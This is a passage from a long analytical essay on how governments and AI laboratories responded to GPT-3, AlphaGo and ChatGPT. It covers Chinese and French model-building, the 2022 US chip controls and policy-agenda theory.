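| BLOOM | BigScience, an international collaboration | 176 billion | 2022 | July 2022 | French public supercomputer |

Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is a dense, pretrained language model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, or more. He counted nine, six of which are in the table: HyperCLOVA, Jurassic-1, Megatron-Turing NLG, Gopher, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and PaLM. The others were Yuan 1.0, from the Chinese server maker Inspur, and two more models from Google and DeepMind. So companies in five countries matched GPT-3's scale within two years.

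Some builders named GPT-3 as the model they were copying. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, described Naver's HyperCLOVA as a Korean variant of GPT-3. Korean made up less than 0.02 per cent of GPT-3's training data, so Naver had an obvious reason to want its own model. It trained the 82-billion-parameter version on 150 billion tokens in 13.4 days, using 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *PanGu-α*, also gave GPT-3's restricted access and mostly English training data as reasons to build a Chinese model, which they trained on up to 2,048 of Huawei's own processors. Both projects meet the test for a response because they have a date, cost a lot, and were linked to GPT-3 by their own builders.

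They were also easy to overlook from Washington. By Cottier's measure, which was the share of each region's searches that were about GPT-3, South Korea came second to China with about a third of China's level. The United States came 17th, with 11 per cent. (Small countries can rank high on this measure, so the exact order means little.)

Nobody went far beyond GPT-3. PaLM, the largest dense model in the table, had about three times as many parameters, while Andy Jones had predicted projects 100 times larger within months. Rivals mostly wanted a GPT-3 of their own, so the third view is much stronger as a claim about matching OpenAI than about an escalating race.

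### Why parameter counts mislead

Wu Dao 2.0 had far more parameters than any other model in the table. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced it with 1.75 trillion, ten times as many as GPT-3. But Wu Dao 2.0 is a sparse model, and each parameter in a sparse model adds much less capability than one in a dense model.

A common sparse design, called a mixture of experts, divides part of the network into many separate blocks, or experts, and sends each token through only one or a few of them. A model with 5 billion shared parameters and 64 experts of 3 billion each would have 197 billion parameters in all. If each token went through the shared part and one expert, it would use only 8 billion parameters, about 4 per cent of the total. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters on every token, so training it on the same text would take about 22 times as much compute.

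Real models show the same gap. In October 2021 Alibaba released M6-10T, a sparse model with 10 trillion parameters. By the figures in Ding and Xiao's *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023), it had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used about one fifty-seventh of the training compute. The extra parameters have some value, because they let a model store more with little extra compute. But Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, knew of no sparse model that had outperformed dense ones, and they chose to build a dense model for Baidu.

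More basically, Wu Dao 2.0 was hard to compare with GPT-3 because, as Ding and Xiao point out, it was a family of models, including separate ones for language and image generation, and no paper clearly describes the version with 1.75 trillion parameters. Its language model came in a dense version with 11 billion parameters and a sparse one with 198 billion.

Parameter counts can also make dense models look more impressive than they are if the builders stop training early. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. PanGu-α had 207 billion parameters but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By this measure, PanGu-α used about 16 per cent of GPT-3's compute, or 22 per cent based on a figure that Ding and Xiao quote. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that the model was under-trained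 and that its errors were still falling when they stopped. This is why PanGu-α is missing from Cottier's list, although it was the first model in the table to be announced.

Even the compute figures can be inconsistent. Ding and Xiao's text puts ERNIE 3.0 Titan at 3,634 units, almost exactly level with GPT-3, but the total in their table works out to only about 490. If the second figure is right, Baidu built a bigger network than GPT-3 but used far less compute to train it. Descriptions of models can also be wrong. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) calls the 540-billion-parameter PaLM a sparse model, but it was dense.

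### Caused by GPT-3, or already under way?

Timing alone can't establish whether a model released after GPT-3 was a response to it or would have appeared anyway. Large language models had been growing for years. By Cottier's estimate, GPT-3 arrived 11 months early, so experts would have expected a similar model around April 2021, the month PanGu-α appeared.

Megatron-Turing NLG, for example, is hard to classify as a response to GPT-3. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes it as a joint effort by Microsoft and Nvidia. Before GPT-3 appeared, both companies had already built models much larger than GPT-2 and had been developing software to train even larger ones, though GPT-3 may have made them more ambitious. Nvidia's software, first published in September 2019, was also used for HyperCLOVA, Jurassic-1 and BLOOM, so part of what made these models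 possible predates GPT-3, even though they seem to be responses to it.

Gopher is similar. Geoffrey Irving said that DeepMind had begun scaling up before the GPT-3 paper and that GPT-3 added a push. Cottier tried to measure that push and estimated a speed-up of six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

Cottier based this number on his judgment of several pieces of evidence, including how early GPT-3 seemed to be, the surge of interest in July 2020, and remarks by Irving and one other researcher. He could not separate the paper's effect from the effects of later publicity or inside knowledge.

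Taken literally, the estimate means that without GPT-3, DeepMind would have trained Gopher around May or June 2021. The lower end of the interval implies a delay of only a month, and the upper end implies a delay until the middle of 2022. So the estimate is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a major change of plan, although the central guess is fairly modest for a result that was supposed to change everyone's mind about scale.

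Cottier ranked publicity among the main things that helped GPT-3-like models spread. He called it "hype", meaning attention combined with the belief that a result is worth following up. He thought donated compute mattered more for teams without much money. He was 80 per cent confident that all the factors on his list were important, but "very uncertain" whether publicity had strongly influenced particular decisions at the leading laboratories. If publicity did matter, some of the response was due to the excitement of July 2020 rather than the scaling curves published in May.

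### Wu Dao and China's state-backed laboratories

The claim that governments ignored GPT-3 looks weakest for China. Ding and Xiao studied 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022 and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories. They found that the Chinese government was much more involved in developing large models than Western governments. It often brought companies and universities together, and it paid for a lot of compute.

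Much of this support came through three laboratories. The most prominent is BAAI, which the science ministry and the city of Beijing sponsor. It seemed to Ding and Xiao to be China's most ambitious attempt to develop AGI. Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen helped with PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Zhejiang Lab, a joint venture of the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba, worked on a very large sparse model trained on a Chinese supercomputer. Ding and Xiao contrast this "big science" approach with the government's traditional research grants, and think it may suit large models better because the models cost so much to build.

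None of the three institutions was founded in response to GPT-3, however. Zhejiang Lab dates from September 2017, Peng Cheng Lab from March 2018 and BAAI from November 2018, all before GPT-2. China had built them for other reasons, and they were available when large language models became interesting. This gave China an advantage over Britain, whose officials in 2021 were still commissioning a study of how much compute the country needed.

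BAAI's later work on Wu Dao is a better test. BAAI dates the project's formal start to October 2020, about five months after the GPT-3 paper. The first Wu Dao language model, which BAAI built with Tsinghua University, came out on 1 December 2020. It had 2.6 billion parameters and took two weeks to train on 64 chips, using about 1/500 of GPT-3's compute. When BAAI presented Wu Dao 1.0 in March 2021, Synced (2021), a site that covers AI research, reported that BAAI wanted to promote "China's own large-scale pretraining models" and to explore general intelligence.

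Tang Jie, the Tsinghua computer scientist who led much of the work, later traced its origins further back. The slides in Tsinghua University's *Super intelligence* place his thinking about large models within a five-year plan that began in 2019, before GPT-3. They also describe GPT-3 as epoch-making, credit OpenAI with leading research on AGI, and present a very large model centred on Chinese as an urgent need. The slides date from after ChatGPT, when a researcher had good reason to present earlier work as part of a plan. But the two accounts are compatible if Tang's group already wanted to build large models and GPT-3 helped turn that interest into a big project.

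People at BAAI talked about a race. In a 2021 video that Ding and Xiao quote, one of its experts warned that if language models became a strategic resource, OpenAI's refusal to offer GPT-3 in China could amount to a "technological blockade". The expert also compared training such models to "an arms race in AI" and said BAAI had a duty to release its own. Du (2021), reporting the launch of Wu Dao 2.0 for the Chinese technology site PingWest, was less sure there was a race but noted that "ranking members of the lab" thought so.

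This is good evidence of a motivational effect on a state-funded laboratory, but much weaker evidence about the Chinese leadership. A laboratory that depends on public money gains from describing its work as a national duty, and Ding and Xiao found that companies also used national pride to advertise their products. Tsinghua University had fairly mundane uses in mind for Wu Dao, such as dealing with paperwork and captioning videos, and Tang's team set up a start-up, Zhipu.AI, to develop them.

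PanGu-α's developers moved half of their 2,048 processors to other experiments halfway through training. Alibaba planned to train a model called PLUG for 120 days but stopped after 35. A government that saw GPT-3 as an emergency would probably have found these teams more chips. No Chinese national programme or budget from 2020 or 2021 is known to name GPT-3 as its reason, and the national AI plan was already three years old. GPT-3 mattered to BAAI and Huawei, and the Chinese state supported the response through existing institutions, but the urgency seems to have come from the laboratories.

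### France lends a supercomputer

France is the clearest case of a Western government helping to build a model of GPT-3's size. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) traces the model, BLOOM, to conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and managers at the two public bodies responsible for Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer with almost 2,700 graphics processors. Wolf and the managers first discussed what such a machine could do for AI, and quickly settled on training a language model with around 100 billion parameters.

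The project requested and received a large grant of computing time. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. It has 176 billion parameters, just above GPT-3's 175 billion. More than 1,200 people signed up, and hundreds contributed directly. The model card reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023) lists the French government first among the funders.

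GPT-3 set the scale of BLOOM, since the grant request proposed a model of similar size, but nobody seems to have argued that France was falling behind. Akiki and colleagues wrote that companies were training such models in private, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might harm. Their stated values were openness, inclusion and responsibility, and they invited researchers from all over the world, which a national catch-up programme would be unlikely to do. BLOOM technically counts as a response, because the French state committed resources to matching GPT-3. But the commitment was a research grant of computing time worth an estimated $3.4 million, and we can infer little from it about how worried French ministers were.

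BLOOM also shows how little other governments were doing. According to Le Scao and colleagues, EleutherAI's volunteers were the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models before BigScience began.

### The chip controls of October 2022

The United States took one major step before ChatGPT's release. On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks earlier, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Because the controls came before the public excitement, they might seem to show that officials had quietly understood GPT-3.

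The rule covered chips that met two thresholds. The first was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The second was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It can do 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, just over the threshold.

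The limit on data exchange may reflect a worry about large language models, because training a model like GPT-3 means linking hundreds or thousands of chips. But supercomputers that simulate nuclear weapons also need fast links, and the same package restricted the supply of chips for Chinese supercomputers, so the limit alone doesn't show that language models were the concern.

Officials explained the rule mostly in military terms. The Commerce Department said China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Thea Rozman Kendler, a senior official there, cited China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal that predates GPT-3. Three weeks before the rule, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had explained the reasoning behind it. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in important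 technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Neither Sullivan in his speech nor the department in its announcement mentioned GPT-3.

There are some indirect links. The National Security Commission on AI, which knew about GPT-3, recommended in March 2021 that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. Sullivan spoke at an event held by an organisation Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Ben Buchanan, who joined the White House in 2021, argued in August 2020, as a Georgetown University researcher, that modern AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data. Chips, which provide the computing power, are much easier to stop at a border than algorithms or data.

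Research on the importance of compute therefore quite likely influenced the controls, since it gave officials a reason to think that chips would decide who led in AI. The evidence that GPT-3 in particular persuaded them is weak. Officials may have gone further in private than in their speeches, but concern about Chinese weapons and surveillance would have been enough to justify the rule without any language model.

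The controls also restricted a rival's access to chips instead of funding or building a competing model, and that rival was China, while GPT-3 came from an American company. They did target a weakness in the Chinese response, its reliance on Nvidia's chips. Of the 26 models that Ding and Xiao examined, only three were explicitly trained without them. In August 2022, two months before the rule, Tsinghua and its partners released a 130-billion-parameter model trained on 96 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100s.

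## Fourth view: publicity and politics create the alarm

Most of the known responses to GPT-3 came from laboratories and companies that already wanted large language models. On the fourth view, governments did so little for reasons mostly unrelated to the technology. A government hurries when huge numbers of people see an event that seems to touch national pride and officials already have a plan that the event can justify. If so, nobody could have worked out from the GPT-3 paper how urgently governments would respond. Sputnik fits this view well, because the satellite surprised the public even though intelligence analysts had expected it.

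### Focusing events and policy windows

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard account of how governments take up new issues. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes its three more or less independent "streams": problems that people want solved, proposals that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. An issue gets onto the agenda when the streams meet in a brief "policy window". A crisis can open a window, and so can a policy entrepreneur, someone who keeps promoting a proposal and looks for chances to get it adopted.

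A policy proposal often has to exist before the crisis. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention tends to move to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, and that most opportunities for policy change pass unused.

In the p × V > C model, a spectacle raises V, because doing nothing would now hurt the government politically, and a finished proposal lowers C. Suppose p is 0.6 and both V and C are 10, so the expected gain is 6. A spectacle that raises V to 14 brings the expected gain to 8.4, which is still below 10. A finished proposal that lowers C to 7 isn't enough by itself, because the expected gain is still 6. With both, 8.4 exceeds 7 and the government acts.

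Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for an event that draws attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains how Thomas Birkland, who studies disasters, later made the term more precise. In his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

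GPT-3 fits this definition badly. Specialists could read about it in May 2020, but the public mostly heard about it in July. Its harms were hypothetical and threatened nobody in particular. Its scaling curve was more like what Kingdon called an indicator, a statistic that tracks a problem. He thought problems usually needed "a little push" from an event before people in government noticed them.

Birkland called these events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract. Attention also doesn't guarantee action. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but American school shootings seldom change the law despite the great attention they get. According to DeLeo and colleagues, policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem builds up, rather than after a single event. After a disaster, legislators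 often just give more money to existing programmes.

Publicity about AI seems similarly selective. Signé cites the researcher Daniel Schiff, who found in 2024 that public attention on social media drew Congress's attention to the economics of AI but not to its ethics.

### The fear of looking foolish

In his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributed inaction to embarrassment. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

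Yudkowsky's explanation was that nobody wants to look panicky, so people act calm and then take one another's calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm gets them to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving no longer looks silly. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but if Yudkowsky is right, it can do more to make people leave.

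Yudkowsky argued that AI would never have a fire alarm. After any advance short of AGI, experts could say the task was easier than it had looked, so nobody could be sure others would take the advance as a reason to act.

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agreed that embarrassment probably makes people slower to act but doubted that they need an alarm. Even real fire alarms often fail. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a ringing alarm, people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in the room. Grace thought concern usually grows through accumulating evidence, growing discussion, and a few people who speak up early and risk embarrassment. An alarm may still help by giving cautious people something objective to point to, so they needn't defend their own judgement.

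Both were writing about precautions against AI, not about competing to build it. But an official who proposes spending a billion dollars on an obscure technology also risks looking foolish, and a famous event makes the proposal easier to defend. Grace's gradual process seems closer to how laboratories came to build large models in 2020 and 2021, since they didn't wait for a signal that everyone accepted.

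Gwern came to think that nobody can foresee which event will set off a panic. In 2022 Gwern predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and ChatGPT soon proved this wrong. In a note added later to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern called Sputnik moments "impossible to predict", partly because ordinary people don't know what would convince them. That claim excused Gwern's own failed forecast, so it deserves some suspicion, but Birkland had said much the same about disasters.

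### AlphaGo's two matches

The main evidence for the fourth view is AlphaGo, a program that DeepMind built to play the ancient Chinese game of Go. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround each other's stones. Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so a computer can't check them all. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and estimate who was winning, and searched only the most promising continuations. According to Quartz, people in 2014 still expected that a machine would need another decade to beat the best players.

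AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won four games to one, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. More than 280 million people in China watched, according to the Beijing investor Kai-Fu Lee, while most Americans barely noticed. In May 2017 AlphaGo went to China and beat 19-year-old Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in all three games, but the Chinese authorities blocked live video of the match at the last minute.

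On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan aimed for China to match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020 and to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government wanted the core AI industry to produce 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) a year by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding, who later co-wrote the survey of Chinese language models, wrote that the 2020 target was about ten times one estimate of the industry's size in 2017.

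### The claim that AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment

Kai-Fu Lee made the claim famous in *AI Superpowers* (2018), which points out that the plan came less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. He wrote that the excitement "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik" but had spurred on Chinese technologists ever since. He ran a venture capital fund in Beijing, so he had a financial interest in a Chinese AI boom.

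Two professors who had advised the government on AI are better witnesses. They told the New York Times, in *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* (July 2017), that AlphaGo had been a sort of Sputnik moment and had paved the way for new funding. An article from the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) adds that the pair helped shape the plan. Traceability requires this kind of testimony, in which participants connect an action to a milestone. But there were only two professors, the newspaper did not name them, and people who draft a plan may like to present it as the response to a historic shock.

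Later writers disagree about which match was the Sputnik moment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* names the 2016 match. The Star Tribune, reviewing Kai-Fu Lee's book, gives the date as 27 May 2017. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, starts the story with President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the world champion's defeat. This would be strong evidence if it came from someone who was with Xi, but the centre was summarising Lee's book.

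### What China was already doing

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The Pentagon announces its "Third Offset" strategy; the Chinese military responds by investing more in AI |
| July 2015 | The State Council includes AI in its "Internet Plus" policy |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Chinese military thinkers hold a workshop on the match; ministries publish a robotics plan |
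| July 2016 | The government names 15 science "megaprojects", none of them on AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | China adds AI as a 16th megaproject; its economic planning agency agrees to fund a deep learning laboratory led by Baidu |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| June 2017 | The city of Tianjin announces a $5 billion AI fund |
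| 20 July 2017 | The State Council releases the national plan |

AlphaGo didn't start China's AI planning. Ding calls it a myth that this planning began with the national plan, and traces important parts of that plan to earlier science policy. In 2016, four agencies issued a three-year "Internet Plus" AI plan to carry out the 2015 policy.

Its goals for 2018 included an AI market worth hundreds of billions of yuan and new computing clusters for very large-scale deep learning. *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, written by experts who worked on the national plan, dates the plan 2015–2030, which puts its start before either match.

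Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have caused China's AI plan. The plan appeared only 54 days afterward, and AI had become a megaproject three months before he played. Chinese science plans also take a long time to write. About 2,000 people helped draft the one that appeared in February 2006, and prominent scientists were already attacking the draft in the autumn of 2004, about 16 months earlier. If the AI plan took even half that long, its drafting began around November 2016. Ke Jie's defeat may have helped win support for the plan or hurried its release.

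Lee Sedol's defeat is a much better candidate, because it came 16 months before the plan. Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" hit their 2016 peak just after the match. The workshop that April, which included people from the Central Military Commission, discussed what the match meant for military command. Ding called the match a "watershed moment" in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*, but he objects to treating the plan as a fresh start.

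The list of megaprojects also fits this version poorly. Four months after a supposed national shock, the government chose 15 scientific priorities and left AI out. It added AI seven months later, after the White House had published its reports and Baidu searches had jumped again in October. Some analysts saw similarities between those reports and the Chinese plan. Ding thought American policy might have served as a partial template, but warned that foreign observers tend to assume other governments see events as they do. The Chinese Academy of Engineering had proposed the AI megaproject under the name "AI 2.0". *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), an article on the same idea, opens with company takeovers and rising investment.

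The plan doesn't read much like an emergency response to a Go program. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo et al., 2017), Rogier Creemers wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot" and compared it to a list for Santa, with some passages included only to soothe rival departments. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the science ministry, which was losing influence, had driven the plan and tied AI to nearly every other science programme it could. In Kingdon's terms, the ministry was a policy entrepreneur. Creemers still expected the government to spend considerable resources on the plan.

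The dates are therefore consistent with the claim that the 2016 match made Chinese leaders take AI more seriously and helped officials who already wanted a national plan. But they can't show that China would have had no plan without AlphaGo. Canada and the United States published AI strategies before China did, even though no Canadian or American champion had lost to AlphaGo.

### South Korea's two days

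South Korea is a clearer example of a government responding to AlphaGo. Two days after the match in Seoul, it announced plans to invest 1 trillion won in AI ($863 million, as converted in CSET's *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*). President Park Geun-hye said that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught the country the importance of AI "before it is too late".

Two days is too short a time to design a trillion-won programme, and part of the money was for a research institute that was reportedly already in the works, according to Gizmodo. Others had proposals ready too. On 16 March, the day after the final game, Korea JoongAng Daily used the match to argue in an editorial, *The AlphaGo shock*, that South Korea relied too heavily on hardware such as memory chips and undervalued software. This pattern is almost exactly what Kingdon's account would predict. It remains unclear how much of the money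 the government would have spent without the match.

### Why AlphaGo and not GPT-3?

| | AlphaGo (2016) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | More than 280 million viewers in China | Specialists in May, a wider public from July |
| National meaning | A foreign-owned program beat a Korean champion at a game invented in China | An American model trained mostly on English text |
| Clarity of the result | Four games to one | Dozens of tests, with some records and some poor scores |
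| Range of abilities | One game | Translation, arithmetic, writing, simple code and more |

AlphaGo was far easier for a minister to understand, but GPT-3 could do many more things. If governments responded mainly to the breadth of a system's abilities, GPT-3 should have alarmed them more.

AlphaGo played only Go, but its methods were broader than that. Yudkowsky thought IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had mostly shown that computers could play chess without techniques that generalise. AlphaGo seemed to him to apply fairly general techniques to Go. An official who drew the same conclusion had a technical reason to care about AI as a whole.

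The order of events also skews the comparison against GPT-3. By 2020 China already had a national plan, state-backed laboratories and an AI megaproject, due in some part to AlphaGo. Having just reorganised its science policy around AI, the government had less left to announce when GPT-3 arrived.

### What would count against this view?

A view built on publicity and ready-made plans can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Its supporters can usually find a recent event and an official who already wanted to act, and if a government does nothing, they can say that the event wasn't dramatic enough or that nobody had a proposal. Deep Blue's victory over a Russian champion drew worldwide attention to an American machine, yet Russia is not known to have started an AI programme because of it. A supporter of the fourth view could reply that Russia had little money in 1997 and no plan waiting, but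 that reply is weak unless somebody checks both claims.

Signé reports a similar complaint that Kingdon's framework is so flexible that it is hard to test. Cairney and Zahariadis tried to fix this by listing observable conditions, such as a technically feasible proposal, an acceptable cost and little organised opposition. A researcher could record which conditions hold before an event and see whether they predict who responds.

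This view would be hard to defend if governments often launched large programmes after results that the public had ignored, with no earlier proposal to draw on. The American chip controls of October 2022 are a partial counterexample, since no public excitement about AI preceded them, but they followed a government commission's advice to keep a lead in chips.

Companies are a bigger problem for this view. Google and its rivals rushed to bid for Hinton's company after AlexNet's win, when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of AlexNet. They had experts who could judge the result and managers who could act on it. Publicity probably matters more to governments, whose leaders have to justify spending to people who can't understand the research papers.

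An event used as a pretext can still have an effect. If officials used the AlphaGo match to get money they would not otherwise have received, the match provoked their government even though the plan was old. To measure the effect, we would need to compare budgets and drafts from before and after the match. The Chinese megaproject list comes closest to allowing such a comparison. The government added AI to it in February 2017, 11 months after Lee Sedol's defeat and before Ke Jie's, so neither match neatly explains the change.

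Governments can also exploit a rival's supposed panic. After China released its plan, Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* contrasted Chinese ambitions with the Trump administration's attempts to cut science spending. Ding said on a Future of Life Institute podcast that important actors would treat China as a bogeyman or a Sputnik-like wake-up call even if its abilities had been exaggerated.

The AlphaGo matches alone can't show how much publicity matters. DeepMind published the program's design and its 5–0 win over the European champion, Fan Hui, in January 2016, about six weeks before the Seoul match. South Korea made its announcement after Lee Sedol's televised defeat, not after the paper, which supports the publicity explanation. But Lee was a much stronger player than Fan, so his defeat was also better evidence of what AI could do. A better test would be a case in which the technology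 changed little while its audience grew enormously.

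## ChatGPT: similar technology, a different reaction

The effects of publicity and technology are easier to tell apart with ChatGPT than with AlphaGo. OpenAI released the chatbot free on the web on 30 November 2022. Google and several Chinese companies responded within months. Governments responded too, but mostly with rules for AI companies.

### What was new

OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a fine-tuned version of a model from its GPT-3.5 series, the successors to GPT-3. That model had finished training early that year, and OpenAI fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. They then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scored replies. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to produce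 replies that scored higher.

OpenAI had already used ChatGPT's training method for InstructGPT, which it released in January 2022. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, said that developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year (*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven, 2023). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, added that standard benchmarks showed little difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and the earlier models. The main additions were training data from conversations, a chat window and free access.

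OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a sensation. Schulman told Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tried the chatbot and liked it, but "no one really raved about it". Staff were more excited about GPT-4, a stronger model that had already finished training. Schulman thought ChatGPT caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and perhaps because it made things up slightly less. Users also taught one another what to do with it. OpenAI's surprise fits Gwern's view that nobody can foresee a Sputnik moment.

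The usual figure for ChatGPT's growth is 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after launch. TikTok took about nine months to reach the same number, according to the American technology think tank ITIF (2023). Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) traces the ChatGPT figure to the bank UBS, which relied on estimates from the web analytics firm Similarweb. But two people with knowledge of the real figures told the New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months. Commenting on that report, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought this number much more reliable, because Similarweb extrapolates from a sample of people's browsing. Even 30 million is a far larger audience than GPT-3 had in 2020.

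### Google's code red

Three weeks after the launch, *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) reported that Google's management had declared an emergency. Advertising had brought in more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue the year before, and a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for adverts than a page of links. One executive called the company's efforts make or break for its future.

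The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) reports that as part of the code red, managers told employees to shift time and resources to AI, Google set up a faster review process for AI products, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came back to help. Pichai denied having issued the code red himself.

*An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) announced a rival chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. Google opened it to the public on 21 March. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, a conversational model Google had been developing for years. Pichai later compared the launch to entering "a souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars.

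On 20 April Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google's motive is a little less certain here. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff they needed to work faster and simplify decision-making, but did not mention OpenAI. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, called the merger Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern says the merger ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model for many kinds of task, so that the laboratory could concentrate on a competitor to ChatGPT.

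The best evidence about what had changed for Google is Pichai's interview with Newton and Roose (2023), *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*. When asked in September 2022 to name Google's competitors, Pichai had not included OpenAI. In the 2023 interview, he said OpenAI's progress was no surprise, because Google had followed GPT-2 and GPT-3 and knew how good OpenAI's people were. He was more surprised by how warmly users received ChatGPT. He said Google had perhaps paid more attention to where such models go wrong, while users also saw their potential.

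As Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai has an obvious interest in denying that a start-up surprised the company technically, but Google did have LaMDA and had announced its very large PaLM model seven months before ChatGPT. In 2025 Pichai said that Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" anyway (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). If so, ChatGPT changed the timing of Google's product more than its direction.

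### Chinese companies and researchers

Chinese companies also hurried to release chatbots. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023, and Alibaba followed with Tongyi Qianwen in April. In *ChatGPT’s rise has China scrambling to catch up*, Gordon (2023) wrote that ChatGPT's success seemed to have surprised the country's technology giants, even though they had invested heavily in AI for a decade. A year after ChatGPT's launch, Che counted more than 100 large language models in China (*OpenAI’s ChatGPT took the AI world by storm a year ago*). By then, the American chip controls of October 2022 had made them harder to train.

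ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT*, a collection of translated interviews from the weeks after the release, shows that Chinese specialists disagreed about the chatbot's importance. Huang Minlie, a Tsinghua University computer scientist with an AI start-up, said China needed its own large models because OpenAI offered access only through its own service. An expert at the Beijing Academy of AI had made much the same argument about GPT-3 in 2021, but ChatGPT brought it a bigger audience.

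Li Di, who ran the chatbot company Xiaoice, thought the excitement about ChatGPT was overblown. He recalled that when GPT-3 came out, "people were surprised but nothing happened". He considered ChatGPT a real research advance but doubted it would disrupt business immediately. Li had a competing product to defend, and he seems to have underestimated how strongly other companies would react, given the rush that followed.

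### Governments

Governments did a lot in 2023, but only some of it was competition.

| Date (2023) | Government | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | UK | About £900 million for a supercomputer and AI computing | Competing |
| 24 April | UK | £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce | Competing at first, then safety |
| 28 April | China | Politburo calls for attention to general AI | Statement without a budget |
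| 4 May | US | $140 million for seven AI research institutes | Research funding under an existing programme |
| 13 July | China | Rules for generative AI services | Regulating |
| 21 July | US | Voluntary safety commitments from seven companies | Regulating, loosely |
| 17 October | US | Tighter chip controls on China | Restricting |
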